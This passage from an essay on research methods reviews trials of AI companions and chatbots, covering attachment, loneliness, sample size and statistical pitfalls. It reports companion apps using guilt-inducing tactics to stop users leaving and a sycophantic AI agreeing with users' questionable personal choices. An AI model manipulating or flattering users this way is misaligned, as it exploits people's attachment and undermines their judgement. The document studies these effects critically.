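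| Outcome | Warm AI compared with cold AI |
|---|---|
| Pleasantness of mood after a chat | +2.53 |
| How engaging the AI was | +7.40 |
| How helpful the AI was | No clear difference |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.34 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
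| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

The mood gain is small, and part of it could come from the cold AI being unpleasant to talk to about a personal problem. The gain also faded. Mood after a chat with a warm AI fell by 0.12 points per session, or more than 2 points over the month. With a cold AI it fell by 0.04 points per session, which was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two declines differ, because a significant decline and a non-significant one can be close in size.

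The fading is clearer in the ratings of how engaging the AI was, where the warm AI was 11 points ahead after the first chat but only 4 points ahead after the twentieth. People got used to the warm AI and slowly came to like the cold one. A company that tests a new personality in one session would overestimate how much people will enjoy it a month later.

The evidence that warm and cold AIs had similar effects on emotional health is convincing. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any difference was very likely small. The topic made a slight difference, with people who discussed emotional issues ending the month 0.06 standard deviations lower in emotional health than people who discussed policy.

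Most of the effects peaked at a moderate dose. The AI was most engaging, and people became most attached to it, at around 0.5, while a dose of 1 seemed to put some people off. A trial with only one warm setting could have missed this and reported a weaker effect. The exact peak is uncertain because it comes from a curve through just five doses. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a natural warmth equivalent to a dose of 0.28, which isn't far from the peak.

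### Sadness at parting

Kirk and colleagues measured attachment mainly through separation distress, by asking participants how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists separation distress as one of four established signs of attachment. The others are wanting to stay close, seeking comfort when upset, and feeling secure enough to get on with life.

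Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and a little faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI. They may have been sad to lose it, but also sorry that a paid and mostly enjoyable study was ending. A second question about missing the study would help separate the two feelings.

People can agree that they feel sad without feeling much, so the researchers added a test of behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Participants earned a fixed wage, so they weren't paid extra for time spent saying goodbye.

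Forty-four per cent of all participants said goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among people who left at once, so saying goodbye seems to reflect attachment, though it also reflects politeness and perhaps curiosity about how the AI would respond. Goodbyes were most common at the moderate warm dose but fairly common at the coldest, and the overall difference between warm and cold models was not statistically significant (p = 0.387). At the coldest dose, 15.8 per cent of those who said goodbye felt more negative toward the AI afterwards, perhaps because it answered them coldly.

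The goodbye test would be harder to interpret in a commercial app. De Freitas describes an audit of five companion platforms that all used manipulative tactics, such as making users feel guilty, when users tried to leave. In such an app, a long goodbye might show only that the app is good at delaying people.

### How an odds ratio becomes 1 in 23

Kirk and colleagues also asked whether some individuals were becoming dependent. They used a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. Someone developing a dependency may want something more while enjoying it less.

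For each participant, the researchers estimated whether liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. Liking was the rating of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and wanting was separation distress. This gave four profiles:

| | Wanting rises | Wanting falls |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rises | Engagement: 45.2% | Satiation: 13.8% |
| Liking falls | Dependency: 23.0% | Disengagement: 18.1% |

The dependency profile was more common with warm models than with cold ones, with an odds ratio of 1.28. The researchers converted this into a number needed to harm, which is how many people have to be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected. The formula is:

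number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The calculation needs actual risks, and an odds ratio alone doesn't supply them. A risk of 20.8 per cent with the cold models fits the published figures, and the steps are then:

1. The odds with a cold AI are 0.208 ÷ 0.792 = 0.263.
2. The odds with a warm AI are 1.28 × 0.263 = 0.336.
3. The risk with a warm AI is 0.336 ÷ 1.336 = 0.252, or 25.2 per cent.
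4. The difference in risk is 25.2 − 20.8 = 4.4 percentage points.
5. One divided by 0.044 is about 23.

So for every 23 people who used a warm AI instead of a cold one, we would expect one more to fit the profile. This figure, the number needed to harm, depends heavily on the starting risk. If only 2 per cent of people fitted the profile with a cold AI, the same odds ratio would give a number needed to harm of about 183.

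The number needed to harm of 23 is also uncertain. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and got a p-value of 0.025, equivalent to about 0.05 in a two-sided test. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would therefore run from about zero to almost 9 percentage points, or roughly one extra case in 12 people. The evidence is stronger for the combination most like real companionship. The number needed to harm was 11 (p = 0.002) when people who discussed emotional topics with a warm AI were compared to people who discussed policy with a cold one.

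A larger problem is the definition of dependency, which depends only on the direction of the changes and not on their size. Kirk and colleagues did run extra checks on the size of the changes, but the figure of 23 doesn't take it into account. Compare Owen with Grace, another invented user:

| | Liking, first to last week | Separation distress, first to last week | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 80 to 78 | 10 to 14 | Dependency |
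| Grace | 60 to 65 | 30 to 90 | Engagement |

Grace is the one to worry about, yet Owen is the one who counts as dependent.

The definition also makes warm models look worse for a reason that has little to do with harm. Their ratings started high and fell as the novelty wore off, while cold models' ratings rose. More users of warm models will therefore meet the "liking falls" condition, even if their separation distress rises no faster. By the last session, users of warm models still found the AI more engaging, on average, than users of cold models did.

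Nothing in the profile shows that someone can't stop using the AI, has lost sleep over it or sees less of their friends. "Enjoying it less but sadder to stop" would be a more accurate name than "dependency". The number needed to harm is still a useful way to present a result, but it has to count something most people would recognise as harm. A study could, for example, count people who tried to cut down and failed.

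### What one session can't show

Everyone in the four-week trial used an AI, so the trial alone can't show how a month of AI use compares with none. For that comparison, Kirk and colleagues used a second group of 1,506 people who had one session and then answered questions roughly a month later. After adjusting for starting scores, people who had discussed policy for a month had slightly better emotional health than the single-session group, by 0.09 standard deviations. People who had discussed emotional topics did not differ from the single-session group.

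Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but people were not randomly assigned to them. People who sign up for twenty sessions may have more free time, or like chatbots more, than people who sign up for one. The month-long group also had a daily routine and regular pay. Any of these differences could affect emotional health, and Kirk and colleagues rightly describe the comparison as non-causal.

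People were more likely to say goodbye after a month than after one session, with an odds ratio of 2.02. If 44 per cent said goodbye after a month, about 28 per cent would have done so after one session, so the share who said goodbye less than doubled.

The trial gives strong evidence that a warm AI was no better for emotional health than a cold one, but much weaker evidence that AI companionship in general doesn't improve it. Randomly assigning people from one pool to twenty chats, one chat or twenty sessions of another activity would have tested both.

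### Other chatbots, other comparisons

Three other trials lasted three or four weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or free conversation. In the version published in March 2025, loneliness and time spent socialising both fell slightly across the groups. The trial had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so both changes might have had other causes, such as holidays or the season.

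People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But people chose how long to use it, so this link, like Gallup's, may not be causal.

The comparisons between voice and text also need care. After the researchers adjusted for daily use, people with a voice chatbot ended the study slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text. But the voices made people talk longer, about 6 minutes a day instead of 4. Someone who types to a chatbot for 6 minutes may be more eager or lonelier than someone who talks to an expressive voice for the same time, so adjusting for time compares different kinds of people. It is safer to report the unadjusted difference between the groups first.

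In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to text with Replika, a popular companion app, or to a control group that played word games such as Wordle and didn't use AI. Both groups were asked to do this for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ in loneliness or social health. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

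Among people who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 62 per cent of the word-game players had gone on playing, while only 22 per cent of the Replika users had kept chatting. This is good evidence that an assigned companion doesn't quickly hook most people. It doesn't show that companions are harmless to the few who keep using them, because only six of the 65 Replika users were still chatting, too few to tell us much.

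Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied advice from AI in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations with GPT-4o about personal dilemmas or had no AI task. One version of the AI agreed with users, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something questionable, such as ending a friendship, so that easy agreement could be harmful.

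Users of the agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral AI, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human company felt less satisfying because the AI came close to matching it.

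That explanation is plausible but not certain, because people weren't randomly assigned to feel more or less understood. The group without AI also didn't answer the weekly surveys, which included the satisfaction question, so satisfaction can only be compared between the two kinds of AI. The agreeable AI may have lowered satisfaction, or talking things through with a neutral AI may have raised it.

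| Trial | Dose | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same AI | More attachment, no difference in emotional or social health |
| Fang and colleagues | At least 5 minutes a day for 4 weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | Loneliness and socialising both fell, cause unknown |
| Guingrich and Graziano | At least 10 minutes a day for 3 weeks | Word games | No difference in loneliness or social health |
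| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations in 3 weeks | A neutral AI | Less satisfaction with human contact, no change in time with others |

The results disagree less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues tested whether warmth matters, and Guingrich and Graziano tested whether a companion is better or worse for people than a pleasant solitary hobby. Neither compared a companion with having nothing to do. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion felt better than students without the app. That comparison is more favourable to the AI, because the benefit includes the effects of having a new activity and expecting it to help.

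The trials also differ in how small an effect they could detect. The Replika trial had 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, so it would often miss a difference of less than about 0.45 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference in satisfaction less than half that size. So "no effect" in the Replika trial is compatible with effects that Kirk and colleagues' much larger trial could have ruled out.

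The choice of outcome also matters. Kirk and colleagues' warm AI was probably sycophantic too, yet it didn't worsen social health, which they measured with questions about loneliness and contact with family and friends. Ibrahim and colleagues asked how satisfying social contact was. Owen could see his friends as often as ever and feel no lonelier, but find them harder work than a chatbot that always takes his side. A long trial should therefore measure loneliness, time with others and satisfaction with that time separately.

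### People whom the trials leave out

All these trials recruited paid volunteers and gave them a chatbot. This makes the comparisons fair but leaves out many of the people whom parents and regulators worry about.

The most obvious gap is the lack of data on heavy users. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged about 5 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, whereas some Replika users chat for hours. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, about 4 per cent of participants already used AI for company or emotional support every day. That is roughly 80 people, or 16 at each dose, which is too few to show whether daily users respond differently.

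People in crisis are missing from these trials partly for good reasons. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants' welfare and gave them a button to stop a chat and report harm. An ethical trial needs such protections, but a lonely person using an app at 3 am doesn't have them. Even without safeguards, a trial can miss rare harms. If a companion caused a breakdown in 1 user in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would probably include no cases.

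The trials also studied adults, although many users are children, who may not respond to a warm AI as adults do. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports survey data from Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media, showing that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion.

Finally, people get attached to companions they chose themselves. Owen picked his companion's name and personality, and its memory holds months of what he has confided. A participant who gets an unfamiliar model for four weeks has much less to lose. De Freitas describes a study in which Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology. They expected to mourn only a pet more. Users' Reddit posts also became sadder after the company removed erotic roleplay from the app.

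Researchers can study AI companion users without assigning them a chatbot, but they then need a fair comparison. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit posts by people who wrote about "my Replika", covering the year before and the year after each person's first post in a Replika forum. They compared changes in these posts with changes in posts by similar Reddit users who hadn't taken up a companion. The Replika users came to use more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, and also wrote more about grief and other people.

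This design controls for differences between people that stay the same over time, such as how gloomy they usually are, but not for events that happen when someone takes up a companion, such as Owen's break-up. The first post may also come long after the first chat. Joining a forum where people discuss loneliness could also make anyone write about it more, whether or not they feel lonelier.

Chat logs give researchers a closer view of how people interact with companions they chose themselves. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. The researchers looked for signs of overreliance, such as depending on the AI to manage one's emotions or letting it make important judgements. At least one sign appeared in 63.2 per cent of the conversations, but visible harm appeared in only 10.5 per cent,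 so signs of overreliance are a poor measure of harm. The logs can't show how common either is among all users, because many people in the original survey didn't donate their chats. Transcripts also leave out most of what happens in a person's life.

The best way to study existing users is probably an experiment that takes their AI away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (estimated effect −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given the AI.

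Participants knew which group they were in, and being asked to give up AI for two weeks may have suggested to them that it is bad for people. The effect on loneliness was still present two weeks after people went back to using AI (estimate −0.16). They may have kept up their new social habits, or they may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Most participants (84.4 per cent) used AI mainly for productivity, so the result doesn't show what would happen if people gave up an AI companion.

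A trial with companion users could copy the design, but taking away a companion might be dangerous for someone who relies on it in a crisis. Changing one feature would be safer. For example, a company could remove guilt-inducing farewells for a random half of its adult users, then compare the two groups' loneliness, separation distress and time with friends over several months. The trial would include heavy users, who would keep the companion they chose.

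## Choosing a sample size and analysing the data

The reranked feeds on X changed warmth toward the other party by about 2 points out of 100. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot still has an effect of that size a week after one conversation. By convention, she accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no effect, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80 per cent power). If she asks for ratings only after the chat, the formula is:

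people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Democrats' ratings of Republicans in the experiments by Lira Luttges and colleagues had standard deviations between about 18 and 24, so 21 is a reasonable guess. For a 2-point effect, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × (21 ÷ 2)², or about 1,730 people per group.

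Most of that variation has nothing to do with the chatbot. Some people rated the other party at 5 before the study and others at 60, and a week later most of their ratings are about the same. If the researcher also asks for a rating before the chat, she can remove much of this variation, which multiplies the number of people she needs by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two ratings. With r = 0.8, this factor is 0.36 and she needs about 620 people per group.

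| Per group | After-scores only | With before-scores (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-point effect | 1,730 | 620 |
| 2-point effect, 16% drop out | 2,060 | 740 |
| 1-point effect | 6,920 | 2,490 |
| 1-point effect, 16% drop out | 8,240 | 2,970 |

Halving the effect quadruples the sample. To allow for dropout, she divides by the share of people she expects to keep, here 0.84.

The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. For ratings taken just before and just after a chat, Lira Luttges and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 in one study and 0.71 in another, and the width of their one-week confidence interval implies about 0.85. A researcher who assumes 0.9 would recruit 330 people per group, but if the true correlation is 0.7, her power is only about 40 per cent. She can check the correlation partway through, without looking at who is in which group, and recruit more people if necessary. *Blinded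 sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance* (2025) describes a way to do this without increasing the risk of false positives.

The formula can also be used to check other studies' plans. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) aimed to recruit 220 people and detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations between a chatbot group and a control group. Comparing only the scores taken afterwards would require about 350 people. So 220 is enough only if the starting scores correlate with the later ones at about 0.6 or more, and any dropout would raise that requirement. A correlation that high is plausible for distress measured a week apart, but a plan should state the correlation it assumes.

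### Whether the first question changes the answer

People who have just rated Democrats at 20 may stick to 20 afterwards to seem consistent, which would hide a real change. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* reported six studies in which asking twice caused little or no bias. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* tested this again with 13,163 Americans and found that asking twice consistently but only slightly shrank the measured effects.

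The larger test is more convincing, but asking the questions before the treatment as well as after it is still the better choice here. Even if asking beforehand shrank a 2-point effect to 1.8 points, about 770 people per group would be enough, less than half the number needed without it. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* warns that an extra survey can also make participants drop out, but nearly two thirds of them would have to do so to cancel the gain in precision. Asking the first questions a week earlier, among questions on other subjects, should make people less likely to remember their answers.

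### Adjusting for the starting score or subtracting it

There are two common ways to use the first rating. The obvious one is to subtract it from the second and compare the average changes. The other is to adjust for it in a regression:

second rating = constant + b × first rating + effect of the chatbot

*Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* explains that subtracting the first rating is the same regression with b fixed at 1, and that ignoring the first rating fixes b at 0. Adjusting for it estimates b from the data. The table shows how many people per group each method needs to detect the 2-point effect.

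| Correlation between ratings | Ignore first rating | Subtract it | Adjust for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,730 | 2,420 | 1,580 |
| 0.5 | 1,730 | 1,730 | 1,300 |
| 0.8 | 1,730 | 690 | 620 |
| 0.9 | 1,730 | 350 | 330 |

Warmth toward a party is stable, so subtracting the first rating and adjusting for it both greatly reduce the number of participants needed, and adjusting is only slightly better. Momentary mood is much less stable. If today's mood correlates at 0.3 with mood next week, subtracting the first rating is worse than ignoring it, because the difference includes the noise from both ratings.

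Adjusting also deals better with chance differences between the groups at the start. Suppose the chatbot group starts at 18 and the control group at 22, and the chatbot has no effect. With a correlation of 0.8, both groups should move toward the overall average of 20, giving expected second ratings of 18.4 and 21.6. Subtracting the first ratings from the second then makes the chatbot group appear to warm by 0.8 points more than the control group. Comparing only the second ratings makes it look 3.2 points colder. Adjusting gives the correct difference of zero.

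Researchers should compare the groups directly. A worse method is to test each group's change separately and conclude that the chatbot group changed significantly while the control group didn't. Bland and Altman (2011) showed in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used* that this can produce false alarms up to 50 per cent of the time with two groups. Suppose ratings in both groups rise by the same amount, and each test has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the rise. Half the time, exactly one test will be significant, and the groups will seem to differ.

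### When many ratings are near zero

People who already give the other party a 0 on a feeling thermometer, as 40 per cent of partisans in the ANES did in 2020, can't give a lower rating. A study of hostile AI content could therefore miss harm to a large part of its sample.

A floor can also make the result depend on the analysis. Lira Luttges and colleagues had Democrats talk to a Republican bot or argue about cats and dogs, then followed up a week later. Many of the 924 people who came back rated Republicans at or near 0. In the preregistered main analysis, which compared average ratings adjusted for starting scores, the Republican-bot group was 1.03 points warmer toward Republicans (p = .16). When the researchers then replaced each rating with its percentile rank and repeated the comparison, that group was 2.36 percentile points higher (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 4.12, p = .009).

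Suppose ten Democrats rate Republicans at 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 10, 15, 30, 50 and 90. If one of them moves from 0 to 6, the average rises by only 0.6, but that person climbs from joint last to fifth from the bottom. If the person at 50 moves to 80, the average rises by 3 and nobody's rank changes. Small movements among the coldest people can therefore change the ranks while barely changing the average, which is more sensitive to large movements anywhere on the scale. A slight warming among people near zero could produce both results, so they don't contradict each other.

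The case for the average is that the researchers chose it before they saw the data and that it gives an answer in degrees. They argue that the bunching near zero violates the average's assumptions, but with more than 400 people in each group, an average is fairly reliable even when ratings bunch together. A version of the analysis that allows for uneven spread and dropout gave almost the same result (1.10 points, −0.46 to 2.66).

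The reason to use ranks is that they keep a few people with high ratings from dominating the result. The researchers had registered a rank test as a secondary check, and when they reanalysed their other warmth results with ranks, the conclusions stayed the same. However, the registered test didn't adjust for the starting score, and they don't report its one-week result. They describe the adjusted version as a deviation from the plan in one part of the appendix and as preregistered in another.

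Choosing an analysis after looking at the data can make the results less reliable. In experiments where each person receives two treatments in turn, researchers often run a preliminary test for lingering effects of the first treatment, then use the result to choose the main analysis. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that the final confidence intervals then typically miss the true value more often than they should. The rank analysis is a different kind of choice, but its p-value warrants similar caution.

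Lira Luttges and colleagues also combined this follow-up with one from the Space Invaders experiment and found a lasting difference of 0.12 standard deviations (p = .02). They couldn't adjust for starting ratings, because the Space Invaders experiment had none. In the larger study, the published correlations imply that the Republican-bot group happened to start nearly 2 points warmer, and adjusting for starting ratings cuts its one-week effect from 0.11 to 0.05 standard deviations. Part of the combined effect is therefore probably due to this difference in starting ratings.

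An honest report would first give the planned result with its confidence interval and state that the difference is not statistically significant. It would then describe the small shift found in a rank analysis, explain that this analysis was chosen because many ratings were near zero, and give the result of the registered rank test. It would also state that the study had only about a 27 per cent chance of detecting a true 1-point effect with the planned test.

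Researchers can best deal with a floor effect before the study, by running a small pilot. If a third of the ratings are 0, they can ask about ordinary voters instead of the party, add questions about anger or avoidance, or name a rank test as the main analysis.

### Five outcomes at once

A study might test whether a chatbot affects warmth, anger, disappointment, party identity and mood, each at the 5 per cent significance level. If the chatbot affects none of them and the five tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

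One common solution is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results a study counts as findings. In the Benjamini-Hochberg method, researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and give each its own cut-off, which is its position in the list divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. These results are invented:

| Outcome | p-value | Cut-off | Finding? |
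|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party's voters | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Anger | 0.018 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Party identity | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Disappointment | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| Mood | 0.310 | 0.05 | No |

They then find the lowest row in which the p-value is no larger than the cut-off, and count that row and every row above it as findings. Without the correction, disappointment would have counted too. A stricter method, which uses a cut-off of 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01 for every outcome, would have counted only warmth.

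Whether a result remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons can depend on which outcomes researchers group together. Zhao and colleagues, who had people give up AI assistants for two weeks, registered loneliness and emotional state as separate predictions and corrected neither. The p-value for loneliness was 0.028. Correcting across just those two outcomes would have raised it to about 0.056, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Their choice was legitimate because they made it in advance, but the main result is less secure than it looks. Kirk and colleagues corrected within groups of related outcomes, such as attachment or wellbeing. They changed the groups after registering them, but repeated the analysis with the original groups, as anyone who changes a plan should, and found the same pattern.

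### When one group loses more people

Unequal dropout, like unequal exclusions, can undo random assignment. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 85.9 per cent of the people who gave up AI for two weeks completed the final survey, compared with 74.3 per cent of those who gave it up for one day. Pay may explain the gap, since the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71.

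If the one-day group had finished at the same rate as the other, by a rough calculation about 37 more of its members would have answered the final survey, for a total of about 274. For dropout alone to create a false effect of 0.10 standard deviations, those 37 would have to be about three quarters of a standard deviation less lonely than the members who stayed, even after adjusting for initial loneliness. That would be a large difference, so dropout probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but it could easily explain part of it.

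Researchers can also give more weight to remaining participants who resemble the dropouts. In Lira Luttges and colleagues' follow-up, the people who didn't return were younger (36 on average, compared with 41), so a young person who did return would count for more. The weighting barely changed the result. Zhao and colleagues did something similar, and their estimates also barely changed. But weighting can correct only for characteristics the researchers recorded. It won't help if people stay away because the chatbot annoyed them and nobody asked about that.

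### Curves and vulnerable users

Fitting a straight line to the data can miss a peak at a moderate dose, like the ones in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Suppose a trial tests an AI at five levels of warmth, and users' average attachment, from the coldest level to the warmest, is 40, 42, 47, 52 and 46. The fitted line keeps rising, so a researcher relying on it would conclude that the warmest AI creates the most attachment, when the second warmest does.

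Kirk and colleagues allowed for this by fitting curves. In their goodbye test, the average difference between warm and cold models was not significant, but the curve showed a relationship with warmth (p < 0.003 for two of its terms). The averages missed this relationship because of the goodbyes to the coldest model.

A curve can also bend to fit noise, so Kirk and colleagues repeated their comparisons with three categories (cold, unchanged and warm). They also compared only the two moderate doses, and only the two extreme ones. If a peak matters to the conclusion, the safest check is a new trial with several doses near it.

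Looking for vulnerable users raises a similar problem, because small groups give noisy results. In Lira Luttges and colleagues' rank analysis of the one-week ratings, the chat had a lasting effect on the more extreme half of Democrats (p = .007). But the test of whether the effect grew with extremity was not significant (p = .11), so the evidence that the chat affects extreme Democrats more than moderate ones is weak.

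Testing for such a difference takes far more people than testing for an overall effect. If half the participants are lonely, detecting a 2-point difference between the chatbot's effects on lonely people and on everyone else takes about 2,490 people per group, four times the original 620. If only a tenth are lonely, it takes about 6,900 per group. Recruiting extra lonely people is much cheaper than enlarging the whole sample.

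Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer (p = 0.021), while hours of daily use made no difference to the effect. This is better evidence than most subgroup results because they tested the difference directly and balanced the groups on both characteristics when assigning people. It still doesn't show that long use causes the greater benefit, because early adopters may differ from later ones in age, work or personality.

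### How to support a claim of no effect

To support a claim of no effect, researchers have to decide on the smallest change that would matter and then show that the true effect is probably smaller. A non-significant result alone is not enough. Lakens (2017) explains the usual method in *Equivalence Tests*. It amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the smallest decrease and the smallest increase that would matter. Using the 95% interval is slightly stricter.

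Kirk and colleagues' comparison of warm and cold AIs after a month gives these answers:

| Outcome | 95% interval (standard deviations) | Excludes effects of 0.20? | Excludes effects of 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional health | −0.05 to 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Social health | −0.02 to 0.10 | Yes | Borderline |

The 90% interval for the one-week thermometer result runs from about −0.2 to 2.2 points. If the smallest change that matters is 3 points, the study shows that no important effect remained on average, but if it is 2 points, the result is inconclusive.

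The choice of margin can therefore decide the conclusion, and researchers choose very different margins. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, treated 0.10 as the smallest standardised relationship of interest. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) allowed differences of up to 0.20 standard deviations between a chatbot and a single AI message, but added this test after the trial. It also used the standard deviation that remains after adjusting for starting scores, which is smaller than the ordinary one. On a thermometer whose starting and final scores correlate at 0.8, a margin of 0.20 would be 2.5 points using the adjusted standard deviation and 4.2 points using the ordinary one.

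A better margin is the smallest change that people notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, where 9 points on a 100-point scale separates patients who feel "slightly better" from those who feel the same. Researchers could find a similar margin for feeling thermometers by asking people whether their feelings about the other party have changed since last month, then measuring how much the ratings changed among those who say "slightly warmer".

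Under the same assumptions as before, showing that an effect is smaller than 2 points takes about 680 people per group if the true effect is zero. Detecting a 2-point effect takes 620, so a study planned to detect one can usually recruit enough extra people to do both.

### A checklist for judging a published study

| What to check | Reason to worry |
|---|---|
| Main result | The abstract features a different outcome or analysis from the one the researchers registered. |
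| Sample size | The plan assumes a larger effect than similar studies have found, or leaves out the correlation between first and later scores. |
| Comparison | The researchers test each group's change separately and never compare the groups. |
| Room on the scale | Many people start at the lowest or highest possible score. |
| Number of outcomes | The registration lists outcomes that are missing from the paper, or the paper doesn't explain which tests share a correction. |
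| Dropout | The paper gives only a total, or one group lost many more people than the other. |
| Doses | A claimed peak depends on one curve, with no simpler comparison to support it. |
| Subgroups | The paper gives a p-value for the vulnerable group but none for the difference between that group and everyone else. |
| Claims of no effect | The researchers give no confidence interval, or chose the smallest change that matters after seeing the result. |

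## Deciding whether a measured change is harmful

Suppose a study passes every check in that list and shows that a chatbot makes Republicans like Ruth feel 3 degrees colder toward Democrats. Whether that is harmful depends partly on what colder feelings lead to. Experiments in the United States have given surprisingly little support to the common assumption that partisans who hate the other side will also bend the rules to keep it out of power.

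### Does disliking opponents damage democracy?

*Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023) reports five experiments with 12,341 Americans. In four of them, participants played three rounds of a trust game with someone they believed supported the other party. This partner was randomly assigned to send them either a large share of the money every time or nothing, apparently because of the participant's party. The generous partner made people much warmer toward the other party, enough to undo about three decades of growing polarization.

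These people also felt more comfortable dealing with opponents. But they were no more supportive of democratic norms, and they were just as loyal to their own party's members of Congress. Broockman and colleagues argue that people facing a concrete political choice have more relevant things to consider, such as the economy or a candidate's positions, than whom they dislike.

*Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes* (Voelkel, Chu and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from three studies with 8,385 people. Some participants wrote about an opponent they liked, some learned what the other party's supporters really think about policy, and some watched a video about the friendship between Joe Biden and John McCain. Feelings toward the other party improved by 2 to 4 points, but support for anti-democratic candidates and political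 violence didn't fall.

Shifts this small make a weak test. Suppose a one-standard-deviation rise in warmth reduced anti-democratic attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations. A 3-point rise in warmth is about 0.14 standard deviations, so it would reduce those attitudes by about 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 8,500 people per group. The trust game is more convincing because it changed feelings much more.

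The largest American test is *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024). Academics and campaigners submitted 252 ideas, and the researchers tested 25 of them on 32,059 people. The last column of the table shows how closely each treatment's effect on animosity matched its effect on the other outcome.

| Outcome (0 to 100) | Average without treatment | Treatments that reduced it | Correlation with effect on animosity |
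|---|---|---|---|
| Animosity toward the other party | 68.1 | 23 | |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 | −0.02 |
| Willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates | 52.5 | 6 | 0.56 |
| Distrust of people in general | 53.5 | 11 | 0.73 |
| Discomfort with contact across parties | 30.7 | 12 | 0.71 |

Academics in the field had forecast a correlation of 0.46 for both undemocratic practices and violence. Some treatments moved feelings and norms in opposite directions. For example, telling people that most Americans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of conflict reduced animosity by about 10 points but increased support for undemocratic practices.

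The correlation of 0.56 for undemocratic candidates is a reason not to dismiss the worry, because voting is how most people could help or stop such a politician. But with only 25 treatments, the rough 95% intervals are 0.21 to 0.78 for candidates and −0.16 to 0.59 for practices, so the true correlations may not differ. A treatment could also have changed both animosity and voting without one causing the other.

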